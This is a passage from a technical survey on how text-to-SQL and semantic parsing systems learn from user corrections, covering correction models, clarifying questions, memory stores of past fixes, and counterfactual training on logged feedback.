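In 15% of the failures on queries with only one error, the user's feedback was wrong or did not describe an edit. In another 29%, the model made the right edit but also made others that the user had not asked for. For example, when one user asked it to drop a condition that the country be the USA, the model also removed the airport's name from the filter. In most of the rest, the model failed to connect the user's words to the schema. One user wanted only left-handed players, and the model added a condition on their date of birth instead of using the database's "hand" column.

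One turn of correction with NL-EDIT helped every parser that the researchers tried, but it helped the better ones much less:

| Parser | Accuracy alone | With one correction | Gain in points | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 61.6% | 20.3 | 41.1% |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 66.6% | 8.9 | 28.0% |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 71.1% | 5.9 | 22.7% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 74.0% | 4.3 | 21.3% |

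RAT-SQL made only 208 errors that the templates could explain, compared with 511 for Seq2Struct. If NL-EDIT had fixed the same share of these errors for both parsers, the gain for RAT-SQL would have been 8.3 points. The actual gain was about half that, because NL-EDIT also fixed a smaller share of RAT-SQL's errors.

The researchers suspect that stronger parsers fail mainly on complicated queries, whose long explanations make the error harder to find. NL-EDIT was also trained only on Seq2Struct's mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes. If the limited training is the main cause, a team that upgrades its parser may also need to collect new feedback to train its correction model.

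### Letting the system ask

These repairs depend on the user noticing and describing the error. Alternatively, the system can ask about the parts it is unsure of, so that the user only has to answer.

In 2016, Luheng He and colleagues built a system that asked crowd workers questions about grammatical parses. It then parsed each sentence again with their answers as soft constraints, which make conflicting parses less likely without ruling them out. The gains were small. The workers' answers were sensible but did not always match the syntax.

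A true answer can push the parser away from the right analysis. If the system asks who ate something in "A group of students ate the cake", most people will say the students, but the grammatical subject of "ate" is "group".

This problem affects semantic parsing less, because a query is supposed to capture what the user means, and people naturally answer questions about what they mean. A milder form of the problem occurs when a database organizes information differently from how its users think of it. For example, someone who asks for "the name" may not know that the table stores first and last names separately.

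Yao and colleagues' 2019 system asks yes-or-no questions, each about a single component of the unfinished query. For the film request, it might ask whether to return the address, and a "no" would prevent the error before the user saw any result. These questions are easy for the user to answer, but each answer gives the system very little information.

Berant and colleagues instead let users choose between complete queries. Their system showed workers explanations of the parser's seven best candidates in random order, and the workers chose the one they thought was right or rejected all seven. The parser's own first choice was correct for 37.1% of the examples, and the workers' choices were correct for 44.6%. Using the parser's first choice whenever a worker rejected all seven raised accuracy to 48.7%.

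The limit was 56%, because none of the seven candidates was right in the other 44% of cases. The gap between the workers and the hybrid was 29 of 700 examples. In each of these, the parser's first choice was correct, but the worker rejected every candidate. Overall, workers made the right decision on 78.4% of the questions.

Choosing from a list takes less effort for the user than writing a correction. The parser also doesn't have to interpret a remark, since every option is already a full query. But the user can only choose from queries the parser has already generated. In SPLASH, the right query was among the parser's candidates in 36% of the test cases, so choosing from them could have fixed at most 36%. NL-EDIT fixed 41%, so it must have built some queries that were not among the candidates.

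### Recent models and the questions they do not ask

Language models can now carry out the whole exchange in ordinary conversation, without templates or a separate correction model. So researchers have moved on to harder requests, in which the user omits essential information that the system has to find out.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *BIRD-INTERACT*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from 600 database tasks with clear instructions. They made the tasks vague or deleted definitions that the system would need. In one task, a museum wants to know which of its artifacts need urgent care. The database contains many scores but no definition of urgency, and the user has a particular formula in mind. A simulated user reveals the missing information if the system asks the right question. Each task also has a follow-up request, which appears only after the system has solved the first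 one.

The benchmark has two settings. In the first, the conversation follows a fixed order, and the system can ask a limited number of clarifying questions before it submits a query. In the second, an agent decides for itself when to ask the user, explore the database or submit. On complete tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the first setting, 16.33%, and GPT-5 had the best in the second, 17.00%. On the first request alone, the best scores were 25.00% in the first setting and 29.17% in the second.

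In the fixed conversation, the system gets a second attempt after a failed query, with feedback from running it. This attempt raised success on the first request by between 0.67 points (GPT-5) and 6.67 points (Claude Sonnet 4). These gains are small, but the feedback described how the query had failed and didn't include a user's description of what they had wanted.

The simulated user had to be built carefully because it has access to the correct query. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions that a user should not answer, such as attempts to extract the solution. Huo and colleagues made the simulator classify each question before replying, which cut the failure rate to as low as 2.7%. They also had human experts play the user in 100 tasks with seven models. The models' success rates with the experts had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates with the new simulator,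 compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator.

These scores are for models from 2025. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on first requests from the same benchmark. It solved 22.8% of them without asking questions and 74.3% when it could question a user simulated by the same model.

Li and colleagues wanted to study questions rather than SQL writing, so they kept only the tasks that the model solved when given every important clarification in advance. This left 171 of the 300 tasks in the smaller version of the benchmark, on which the 74.3% is based, and 225 of the 600 in the larger one. If the model had failed all the discarded tasks, it would have solved 42% of the 300. Missing information is therefore only part of the difficulty, and a correction that only supplies it would not be enough for the discarded tasks.

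Even on the tasks it could solve, the model stopped asking too soon. The requests had 3.6 ambiguities on average, but it asked 2.3 questions. In 40% of the tasks it got the right result without asking about every ambiguity, so some of its assumptions happened to be correct. When Li and colleagues told the model to ask ten questions, accuracy rose to 88.9%. But about half of these questions concerned unimportant details or things the user could not answer, and few people would put up with ten questions before every query.

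They then had the model keep a list of its open questions outside the conversation, and did not let it submit a query until it had asked or deliberately dropped each one. The model asked 4.2 questions on average and solved 81.3% of the tasks. On the larger set, the list led the model to ask about more of the ambiguities, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in nine open-source models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They generated questions with two reasonable readings and gave each simulated user one of them. On the questions based on BIRD databases, the models averaged 20.3% when they had to answer at once, 64.6% when they could ask and 72.4% when they knew the intended reading from the start. In these runs, the models were also told what kind of ambiguity to expect. When they had to diagnose it themselves, the average with asking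 fell from 64.6% to 53.7%.

After a relevant reply, the models' accuracy was within three points of what it was when they had the same information in advance. They lost far more accuracy by not asking, often because they did not notice the ambiguity. They classified about half of the ambiguous questions as having a single clear answer.

The models also tended to make the same assumptions. On questions where at least five models favoured one of the readings, 94% of the models with a preference favoured the same one. Models will therefore often answer correctly without asking for clarification when the user means the more obvious reading, but almost all of them will get it wrong when the user means the other.

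This is a strong reason to keep user corrections even in a system that asks questions, since the system is unlikely to ask about the address when the model gives that answer high confidence.

### When a model has the right feedback and still fails

The ABISS users' replies are never vague or mistaken, and they come before the model answers. A correction comes after the model's wrong answer is already in the conversation. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation, though with problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge instead of SQL.

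A model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the right answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. It then wrote feedback that explained the mistake without giving away the answer. The first model tried again, with all the earlier attempts and feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds.

Detailed feedback helped models much more than feedback that said only that an answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than with the simpler kind. But every model levelled off, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement, below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the good feedback. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25% short of that level.

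The researchers then looked at the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 had still not solved after ten rounds. Depending on the model and the test, they attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not act on it properly. Most of the other failures came from poor feedback. The percentages cover only these unsolved problems, so they do not mean that models ignore most of the feedback they receive. The 100% figures also rest on few cases, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

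"Resistance" may also be too strong a word for some of these failures. A model can identify its third step as wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. The clearest sign is an artificial task in which models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16. No model got above 20%, whatever the feedback. Multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance, because a model could make progress just by trying another option, but the models often returned to one or two answers already shown to be wrong.

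Jiang and colleagues could not find out why the models kept giving wrong answers after being corrected. This was no more common when a model had been confident in its first answer, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps, and it happened on different problems for different models.

Correcting a query is easier than this in one important way, because the user can state the answer. The feedback in these experiments had to hide it, while the worker in the film example named the right column. The replies in ABISS also settled the point in question, and the models used them well. A model from 2026 would probably have little trouble with the film correction. The results from *Feedback Friction* are more relevant to complaints such as "these totals look too high", where the user knows something is wrong but the model has to find the fault. None of these experiments measured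 how often current models fail to apply an accurate, complete correction to their own wrong queries.

In each round, Jiang and colleagues had the model generate 25 new answers, discarded any it had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy improved but stayed below the ceiling. A text-to-SQL system could use the same partial remedy by keeping a list of the queries the user has rejected in the current conversation. It would never return the addresses twice, but it would still need the user's words to choose the location's name over its ID.

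## How can corrections be reused without retraining the model?

A list of rejected queries helps only until the conversation ends. A memory store keeps the lesson for later users.

With the film correction, this takes four steps:

1. Write a note that makes sense on its own. A language model could turn the exchange into something like "If a user asks for locations without naming a column, return Location_Name".
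2. File the note under a key, usually the question that went wrong.
3. When a new question arrives, find the stored keys that are most like it.
4. Put the notes filed under those keys into the model's input, next to the new question.

Step 3 usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the new question q with a stored key k by their cosine similarity:

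$$\text{sim}(q, k) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

Here E(q) and E(k) are the two embeddings, and the score is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. A request for locations with "water" in their names would score high against the film request, so the model would receive the note before writing its query. Many systems also store the question with the query the user finally approved, as an example for the model to imitate.

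Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) introduced this design with GPT-3 in *MemPrompt*. In their example, a user asks for a word similar to "good", gets "wood", and explains that they want a word with a similar meaning. The system retrieves that explanation when the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised".

### Practising with a simulated expert

Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, tested the idea on BIRD's development set, which covers 11 databases. They randomly split each database's questions into two halves. On the first half, an agent built on GPT-4o practised with a simulated expert. The expert was another instance of GPT-4o, which had the gold query and the annotators' hints about the database. It ran each query the agent proposed, compared the result with the gold query's and explained what to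 fix. The exchange continued until the query was right or the conversation reached its limit, normally 25 steps. The agent then answered questions using its memory, without the expert.

The memory had four levels, each of which kept everything from the level below. The lowest held only questions and their confirmed queries. The second added advice, which the agent wrote by listing its mistakes, picking out the expert feedback that fixed them, and rewording that feedback to apply to other questions. The third added subtasks with matching fragments of SQL, and the fourth added facts about the database, such as which values to filter on.

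Cook and colleagues also compared two ways of using the memory. A plain agent followed a fixed template that inserted the stored examples most similar to the question. A step-by-step agent planned its own work and decided what to search for. The table shows execution accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Contents of the memory | Plain agent, repeated questions | Plain agent, new questions | Step-by-step agent, repeated questions | Step-by-step agent, new questions |
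|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.1 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Confirmed question–query pairs | 77.4 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 49.4 |
| Pairs and advice | 64.5 | 43.7 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| Pairs, advice and subtasks | – | – | 81.3 | 49.5 |
| Pairs, advice, subtasks and facts | – | – | 81.7 | 51.3 |

The results for repeated questions mostly measure recall, since the agent had already solved about 92% of these questions with the expert's help and stored the answers. Even so, the plain agent later got almost a quarter of them wrong. The new questions are a better test of learning. On these, the full step-by-step agent's score rose from 32.4% to 51.3%.

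Most of that gain came from the confirmed pairs. With only these pairs in memory, the step-by-step agent gained 17.0 points and the plain agent rose from 34.1% to 47.0%. A confirmed pair is a labelled example, so annotators could have produced nearly the same pairs by writing gold parses for the same half of the questions before release. The expert's explanations still mattered during practice because they led the agent to the right queries. But once it had those queries, the advice, subtasks and facts together added only 1.9 points, and the differences between the upper levels are small enough that some may be noise.

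The plain agent's final score on new questions was lower with advice (43.7%) than without it (47.0%). Cook and colleagues suggest that the extra text sometimes distracted the model from details of SQL syntax, although it helped with joins and aggregation. The step-by-step agent could reason about what it retrieved and ignore what did not fit.

BIRD's annotation errors also affect these results. An expert working from a faulty gold query keeps rejecting correct answers until the agent reproduces the error. If the same annotators made similar mistakes in both halves of the data, some of the improvement on "new" questions could come from learning those mistakes.

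### Finding a note from a draft query

Searching for stored notes by question similarity can miss the one the model needs. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a purchases table whose "brand" column is often empty and whose "name" column has entries like "Nike Air Max". A query that filters on "brand" misses many products. The agent needs a note to look for brands in "name", but the user's question mentions neither column. In the illustration, the search instead finds an old example that filters on product category. The agent copies that filter into its new query, which adds an error without fixing the original one.

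The TK-Boost system therefore lets the agent write a draft first. Each note has conditions that describe the queries it applies to by their SQL keywords, tables, columns and data types. The note about brands applies to any draft that filters on the "brand" column. The system breaks the draft into parts, finds the notes whose conditions match each part, and tells the agent what to change.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the notes the same and varied how the agent received them. On one part of Spider 2.0, GPT-4.1 answered 27.7% of questions correctly without notes. Accuracy rose to 31.7% when the system picked notes by question similarity and supplied them before the agent wrote any SQL. It was 35.6% when the agent received all 80 notes as feedback on its draft, and 44.6% with TK-Boost, which typically retrieved two to eight notes for each part of a query.

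In the TK-Boost experiment, unlike in Cook and colleagues' work, well-written notes helped much more than examples. Stored pairs retrieved with TK-Boost's method reached 32.7%, 11.9 points below the notes. To write each note, TK-Boost identified the change that mattered by editing a wrong query one clause at a time until it returned the right result. This process needs the gold query for every practice question, so the notes come from labelled data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about corrections in users' own words.

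A note can also seem useful at the next step but do little to help the agent finish the task. In *Learning to Retrieve*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) paused an agent at the seventh step of 40 BIRD-INTERACT tasks and continued each one in three ways. With a memory chosen by keyword matching, the agent's next action was valid in 62.5% of cases, but only 10% of the tasks (four) succeeded. With a memory chosen by a small model trained to predict usefulness, 60% of next actions were valid and 20% of the tasks (eight) succeeded. Without any memory, the rates were 55% and 7.5% (three tasks). With so few successes, this test alone is weak evidence, but on the full benchmark the agent solved 33.0% of first requests with the trained selector, 29.2% with keyword matching and 23.3% without memory. The agent's own weights did not change, but the selector needed about 7,000 training examples, most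 of them artificial.

### One old correction, three repairs

A retrieved correction may be relevant only in part. Liu and colleagues designed MIRA, the text-to-SQL memory mentioned earlier, for corrections that fix several things at once. In their example, a past correction to a count of customers made three changes. It required each customer to have an order, counted each customer only once and left out inactive customers. In simplified form, the corrected query was:

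```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c INNER JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.status = 'active'
```

Now the parser has to list customers, including inactive ones and those who never ordered. It writes:

```sql
SELECT c.id
FROM customers c LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
```

The only fault is that a customer with three orders appears three times. A system that applies the whole old correction removes the duplicates, but it also drops every customer without an order and every inactive one. The new query runs without an error, so the user may not notice that customers are missing.

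MIRA first splits the old correction. It looks for a repaired version of the old wrong query that returns the right result, then groups the changes that depend on each other. It undoes one group at a time, leaving the others in place. If the question and the data show that the query now does something the user did not want, MIRA stores that group as a separate item in memory.

When a new query arrives, MIRA searches for items that resemble either the question or the structure of the SQL. It uses a matching item only if the current question requires the same behaviour and the current query has the same fault, and it can run a small read-only query on the database to check. In the example, the data include customers without orders and inactive customers, and the question covers both, so MIRA discards those two repairs.

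Finally, MIRA adapts the remaining item to the new query. The old fix was `COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)`, but the new query lists customers instead of counting them, so the right change is `SELECT DISTINCT c.id`. MIRA leaves the rest of the query unchanged and falls back on the original if the rewrite fails to run.

Liu and colleagues tested MIRA on 1,785 queries from three parsers, using about a quarter of each database's questions to build the memory. For BIRD they used the corrected version of Mini-Dev that came out of the annotation audit, so faulty gold queries are less of a concern than in Cook and colleagues' experiment. MIRA fixed 261 of the 655 wrong queries and broke 18 of the 1,130 right ones. Overall accuracy therefore rose by

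$$\frac{261 - 18}{1785} = 13.6 \text{ points}$$

The gain was 16.53 points on BIRD and 8.78 on ScienceBenchmark, a set of questions about scientific databases. MAGIC, an earlier method that turns past mistakes into general guidelines, fixed almost as many queries, 247, but broke 80. A version of TK-Boost adapted to this test fixed 239 and broke 178. The test put TK-Boost at a disadvantage, because it was built to guide a parser while it works and here had to correct finished queries from other systems.

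Removing parts of MIRA shows what each contributes. These results are for 371 BIRD queries from one parser.

| Version | Queries fixed | Queries broken |
|---|---|---|
| Full MIRA | 42 | 3 |
| Without splitting corrections | 29 | 10 |
| Without checking against the database | 40 | 14 |
| Without adapting the repair | 34 | 12 |

Without the check, MIRA still fixes almost as many queries but breaks nearly five times as many. Using the memory when it isn't needed is a serious risk for a parser that, like this one, is already right 80% of the time.

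Two things limit what the experiment shows about learning from users. The past corrections were pairs of wrong and right queries taken from the benchmarks, so they represent only users who can supply the full SQL. Also, neither the main comparison nor the tests of MIRA's parts included a run with an empty memory. GPT-5, the corrector, could inspect the database and might have spotted some of the 261 errors without the past corrections.

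MIRA needed only one memory for 225 of its 261 successful repairs. Combining memories seems to be much harder. *MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,600 new requests derived from 823 verified queries, and adding a memory raised their average accuracy from 37.1% to 50.0%. With the memory, accuracy was 88.2% on requests that only reworded an old question, but 14.8% on those that had to build an old calculation into a new kind of query. Average accuracy was 56.7% when a request drew on one past query and 29.7% when it drew on several. When a request needed a new structure and drew on several past queries, the system found all the relevant queries in 90.8% of cases but got only 9.9% right, so failed searches don't explain the low accuracy.

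### Verdicts and corrections on banking tasks

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares what a system can retain from a verdict with what it can retain from a correction, which the text-to-SQL experiments do not. It uses agents that serve customers of a simulated bank. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then take the right actions, such as updating an account. A program checks whether the bank's records are correct at the end.

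The agent attempted the same 97 tasks in each of four rounds. After each attempt, it could write one lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, the feedback showed only whether the attempt had succeeded, so after a failure the agent could record what to avoid but could not present any action as the correct one. In the other condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

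With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. Learning from verdicts raised this to 10.3%, and learning from corrections raised it to 17.0%. Of the 84 tasks the agent never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the agent's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Tablan and colleagues did not test that model with verdicts alone.

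The feedback in this experiment contained no errors, unlike real users' feedback. A more serious problem is that the tasks were repeated, so an agent that has received the right sequence of actions may only need to remember the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's wording varies and that each model did better when it read the other's memory. But a stored answer would also help a different model if it faced the same task, as it did here.

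The first-round results suggest that little carried over between tasks. By the end of that round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, but the agents with memory showed no statistically detectable improvement over the baseline. They clearly improved only when tasks were repeated. Tablan and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correction can prevent the same failure from recurring, and that it does so better than a verdict, but it does not show that agents learn to handle new kinds of request.

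All three researchers work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They have released their data and test code, so others can check the results, but they ran each condition only once.

### Notes that go out of date

A user's correction can become wrong later if the database schema changes. *EvoSchema* (2026), a study of how parsers cope with changing databases, groups schema changes by their effect on the correct query. Renaming a column means changing every query that uses it, and splitting or merging tables can require a full rewrite. Adding a column that is irrelevant to the question leaves the correct query unchanged.

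Some of these changes are easy to notice. If the theme park renames Location_Name to Venue_Name, a query based on the old note fails with an error message. But if the park adds a Public_Name column and stops updating Location_Name, the query still runs and returns outdated names. An old note can also lead to wrong results without an error when the schema hasn't changed. Wang, Pei and colleagues mention the month a company's fiscal year begins, which can change while every table stays the same.

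None of the text-to-SQL experiments above changed the database after filling the memory, so they don't measure this damage. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a simple way to measure it in agents. A calendar tool always gives the correct meeting room, B, while the agent's memory is empty, contains room B, or contains an old entry for room A. If the agent does worse with the old entry than with an empty memory, the paper counts the difference as harm done by the memory. A similar test for text-to-SQL could change what a column means while leaving the old notes in place.

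Tests on everyday facts suggest that models are poor at spotting outdated notes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information makes an earlier memory invalid. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions. They also had trouble recognizing that one change can invalidate several related memories. In a database, replacing a table would invalidate every note about its columns.

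One partial remedy is to record which tables and columns each note is about, as the text-to-SQL system *SDAM* (2026) does. When the schema changes, an administrator could then find and recheck the affected notes. This would not catch the fiscal-year problem, which would probably go undetected until a user complained. *RegimeCouncil* (2026), which studies that situation, points out that a complaint may reveal that a stored fact caused harm but not supply the new value. The system must then either stop using only that fact or treat the rest of its memory as unreliable too.

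### Contradictory notes and growing stores

Suppose the park's marketing team wants location names and its maintenance team wants addresses. Each corrects the parser in turn. If the latest correction always replaces the previous one, the teams will keep undoing each other's work.

Notes from different teams can contradict each other and both be right, so the memory should keep both and record which team each belongs to. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this case from two others, in which the facts have changed since the first note or the first note was wrong from the start. In those two cases, the newest note should normally take precedence. A contradiction alone does not show which case applies. When *Memanto* (2026), a general memory system for agents, detects a contradiction, it has the agent replace the old note, keep it, or save both and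 flag them for a person to review.

Even a careful reviewer may find no answer in the notes. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects conflicts of this kind, such as when a user repeatedly takes up and drops a habit. If the question does not make clear which phase the user is in, the paper treats the conflict as impossible to settle from any single memory. In the theme park case, the sensible response would be to ask who wants the list or what it is for.

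Other conflicts arise because the system stored something it should have forgotten. A user who says "give me the addresses this time" wants them only for the current task. *MindMemOS* (2026) therefore keeps corrections that concern only the current task out of its lasting memory. To do this, the system must judge whether a correction also applies to later tasks, and one like "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations" leaves that unclear.

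Even a store without errors or contradictions becomes harder to use as it grows. Cook and colleagues found that once the stored examples covered most of the knowledge new questions required, further examples added little and made the right ones harder to find. Showing the model more examples does not solve this. Wang, Kuang and colleagues found that one to three memories worked about equally well, but larger numbers lowered the success rate.

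Madaan and colleagues expected stores of feedback to grow too large and intended theirs to be temporary. It would keep a system from repeating its mistakes for a week or a few months, until developers used the collected feedback to train the next version of the model.

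## How can corrections be turned into changes to the model's weights?

Logged feedback gives developers less information for training the next version of a parser than labelled pairs do. For each question, the log usually contains only the user's reaction to the one output the old parser chose, which is called bandit feedback.

If annotators have not supplied the right query for a question, reinforcement learning normally relies on trial and error, in which the parser produces many parses, runs them and compares the results with a known answer. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, studied a case in which even the answers were hard to obtain. Their parser handled questions about OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map database. It lists 951 hotels in Paris, too many for a crowd worker to count reliably.

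They used counterfactual learning, which estimates from an old system's log how well a new system would have done. This is easiest if the old system sometimes chose its outputs at random. Suppose it answered the film request with the address query 80% of the time and the name query 20% of the time. The name query would appear less often in the log, but developers could correct for this by dividing each reward by the probability that the old system chose that output, called its propensity. The reward for each name query would then be multiplied by five (1/0.2), which removes the bias towards the query the old system chose more often.

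Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that commercial systems rarely work this way, because it means deliberately showing people worse outputs. These systems always show the output they rate highest, so every propensity is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing.

### A log of three parses

Without propensities, the simplest objective is to make well-rewarded parses more probable:

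$$V(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, p_w(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here x is a question, y is the parse the old system showed, r is the user's reward between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that the new parser, with weights w, assigns to that parse. Training adjusts w to maximize V.

Take a log with one right parse (reward 1), one half-right parse (0.5) and one wrong parse (0), each for a different question. The table shows five ways the new parser could treat them. The last column is for a reweighted objective, which divides by the total probability of the logged parses:

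$$V_R(w) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, p_w(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t p_w(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

| New parser | p(right) | p(half-right) | p(wrong) | V | V_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Repeats the whole log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drops the wrong parse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Keeps only the right parse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Barely keeps the right parse | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 |

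The plain objective is at its maximum of 0.50 when the new parser repeats everything the old one did, including its mistakes. Dropping the wrong parse doesn't increase the objective, and giving the half-right parse a probability of 1 maximises that parse's contribution. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, in general, any parser that gives probability 1 to every logged output with a positive reward maximises V.

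Reweighting fixes this because probability spent on a bad parse now lowers the score. The effect of a small change in one parse's probability is

$$\frac{\partial V_R}{\partial p_t} = \frac{r_t - V_R}{\sum_u p_u}$$

so training raises the parses whose reward is above the current weighted average and lowers those below it. Before training, the average is 0.5 and the three slopes are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. The right parse goes up, the wrong one goes down, and the half-right one stays where it is.

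But once the average rises past 0.5, the half-right parse is below average, and training lowers its probability too. The score is perfect if a single top-rated parse keeps some probability, however little, and the rest have none. The parser in the last row of the table meets this condition, but it would almost never produce the right parse. Stopping training early, when accuracy on separate validation questions peaks, avoids this extreme.

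Reweighting does not determine which outputs become more likely when others become less likely. If the parser returns addresses less often, it may return names or location IDs more often. A second model can help if it is trained on the log to predict the reward of any output, including outputs that no user has seen. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) tested this on machine translation with simulated feedback in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. For German talks, they reported a gain of 0.67 points from reweighting alone and 2.02 with the reward predictor, measured in BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. When the old system had chosen at random and recorded its propensities, the best gain was 2.09, so the missing propensities made very little difference in that experiment.

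### Marking the wrong part of a parse

A single reward for a whole parse loses information when only one part is wrong. Lawrence and Riezler's parser read "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance" and searched for the map tag "landuse: retail" when it should have used "shop: florist". The rest of such a parse can be correct, so users marked separate statements about it, such as the town, the kind of place and the distance, as right or wrong. A script then traced each mark back to the tokens (the words and symbols of the parse) that had produced the statement.

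The token-level objective gives each token its own reward:

$$V_T(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j} r_{t,j}\,\log p_w(y_{t,j} \mid y_{t,<j},\, x_t)$$

The probability of a parse is a product over its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum with a separate term for each token. Training makes the tokens that the user approved more likely, because they have a reward of 1, and leaves out the tokens marked wrong, which have a reward of 0. If the user approved the whole parse, this is the same as ordinary supervised training on that parse. The method only reinforces tokens that the old parser produced.

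Lawrence and Riezler trained a first parser on 2,000 labelled pairs and used it to parse 1,000 more questions. Nine people judged the 995 valid parses, with one person judging each parse. Each judgment took 16.4 seconds on average, for a total of about four and a half hours, and 728 of them took less than 10 seconds. The researchers also simulated feedback on 22,765 parses by comparing each token with the gold parse. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that are correct.

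| Training on the log | Human feedback (995 parses) | Simulated feedback (22,765 parses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised training on fully approved parses | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain objective | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level and reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained one point, while the obvious approach of treating the 531 approved parses as labelled data gained a third of a point. The best method's advantages over that approach and over the original model are both statistically significant, but one point is a small gain. The simulated log gave a gain of about seven points (7.45 in the paper's text, though its results table supports 6.96). The approved parses alone provided more than four fifths of that gain, and marking individual errors added about 1.2 points.

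It is not entirely clear why reweighting helped in these results. Its denominator covers the whole log, while a neural network trains on small batches, here of 80 examples. Lawrence and Riezler therefore computed the denominator with slightly older weights and refreshed it periodically, and they acknowledge that this loses the formal justification. Between refreshes, the denominator is constant, so it changes the size of an update but not its direction, and updates no longer push the model away from below-average parses. Reweighting still helped with the simulated log when they refreshed the denominator regularly, but it made no difference when they computed the denominator only once.

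The parser mostly learned vocabulary. Of the test questions that the best method fixed after human feedback, 90% needed a different map tag and 4% needed a different query structure. This may be partly because a program had generated most of the questions from a list of tags and phrases. The nine judges had not asked the questions themselves and had no stake in the answers.

Lawrence and Riezler suggest that a live system could replace a part the user has marked wrong by moving down its list of candidates to the best parse without the rejected statement, or by letting the user pick the right value from a menu. A user who writes a remark has often already named the replacement.

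### Learning to understand the remark

Labutov and colleagues worked with remarks like "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". To learn from one, a system has to work out which parse it implies, and that is itself a parsing problem. They therefore trained two parsers together. The task parser sees only the question u. The feedback parser sees the question and the remark f, and it knows which parse ŷ the user has rejected. Their joint estimate of the right parse y is

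$$P(y \mid u, f, \hat{y}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; P_{\text{task}}(y \mid u)\; P_{\text{feedback}}(y \mid u, f, \hat{y})$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A parse scores well only if it is a plausible reading of the question and also fits the remark.

There are far too many possible parses to score them all, so the training loop samples some:

1. Train both parsers on a small set of labelled questions.
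2. For a logged question, draw a starting parse from the task parser.
3. Draw a rival from the feedback parser, and discard it if it is the parse the user rejected.
4. Divide the task parser's probability for the rival by its probability for the current parse. If the ratio is at least 1, the rival takes over. Otherwise it takes over with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the accepted parse with the highest joint score.
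6. Treat it as the gold parse, update both parsers, and go on to the next question.

In the film example, suppose the task parser gives the name query a probability of 0.2 and a query for location IDs 0.1. The feedback parser, whose input includes the remark about wanting the name, gives them 0.7 and 0.05. If the ID query is the current parse and the feedback parser proposes the name query, the ratio of their task-parser probabilities is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the name query replaces the ID query. The name query also has the higher joint score, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 compared with 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the ID query, so it becomes the label. The task parser then learns to produce the name query without the remark.

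The labelled questions in step 1 are essential because, without them, the feedback parser could learn to ignore the remarks and match the task parser's output. The two parsers would then reinforce each other's mistakes.

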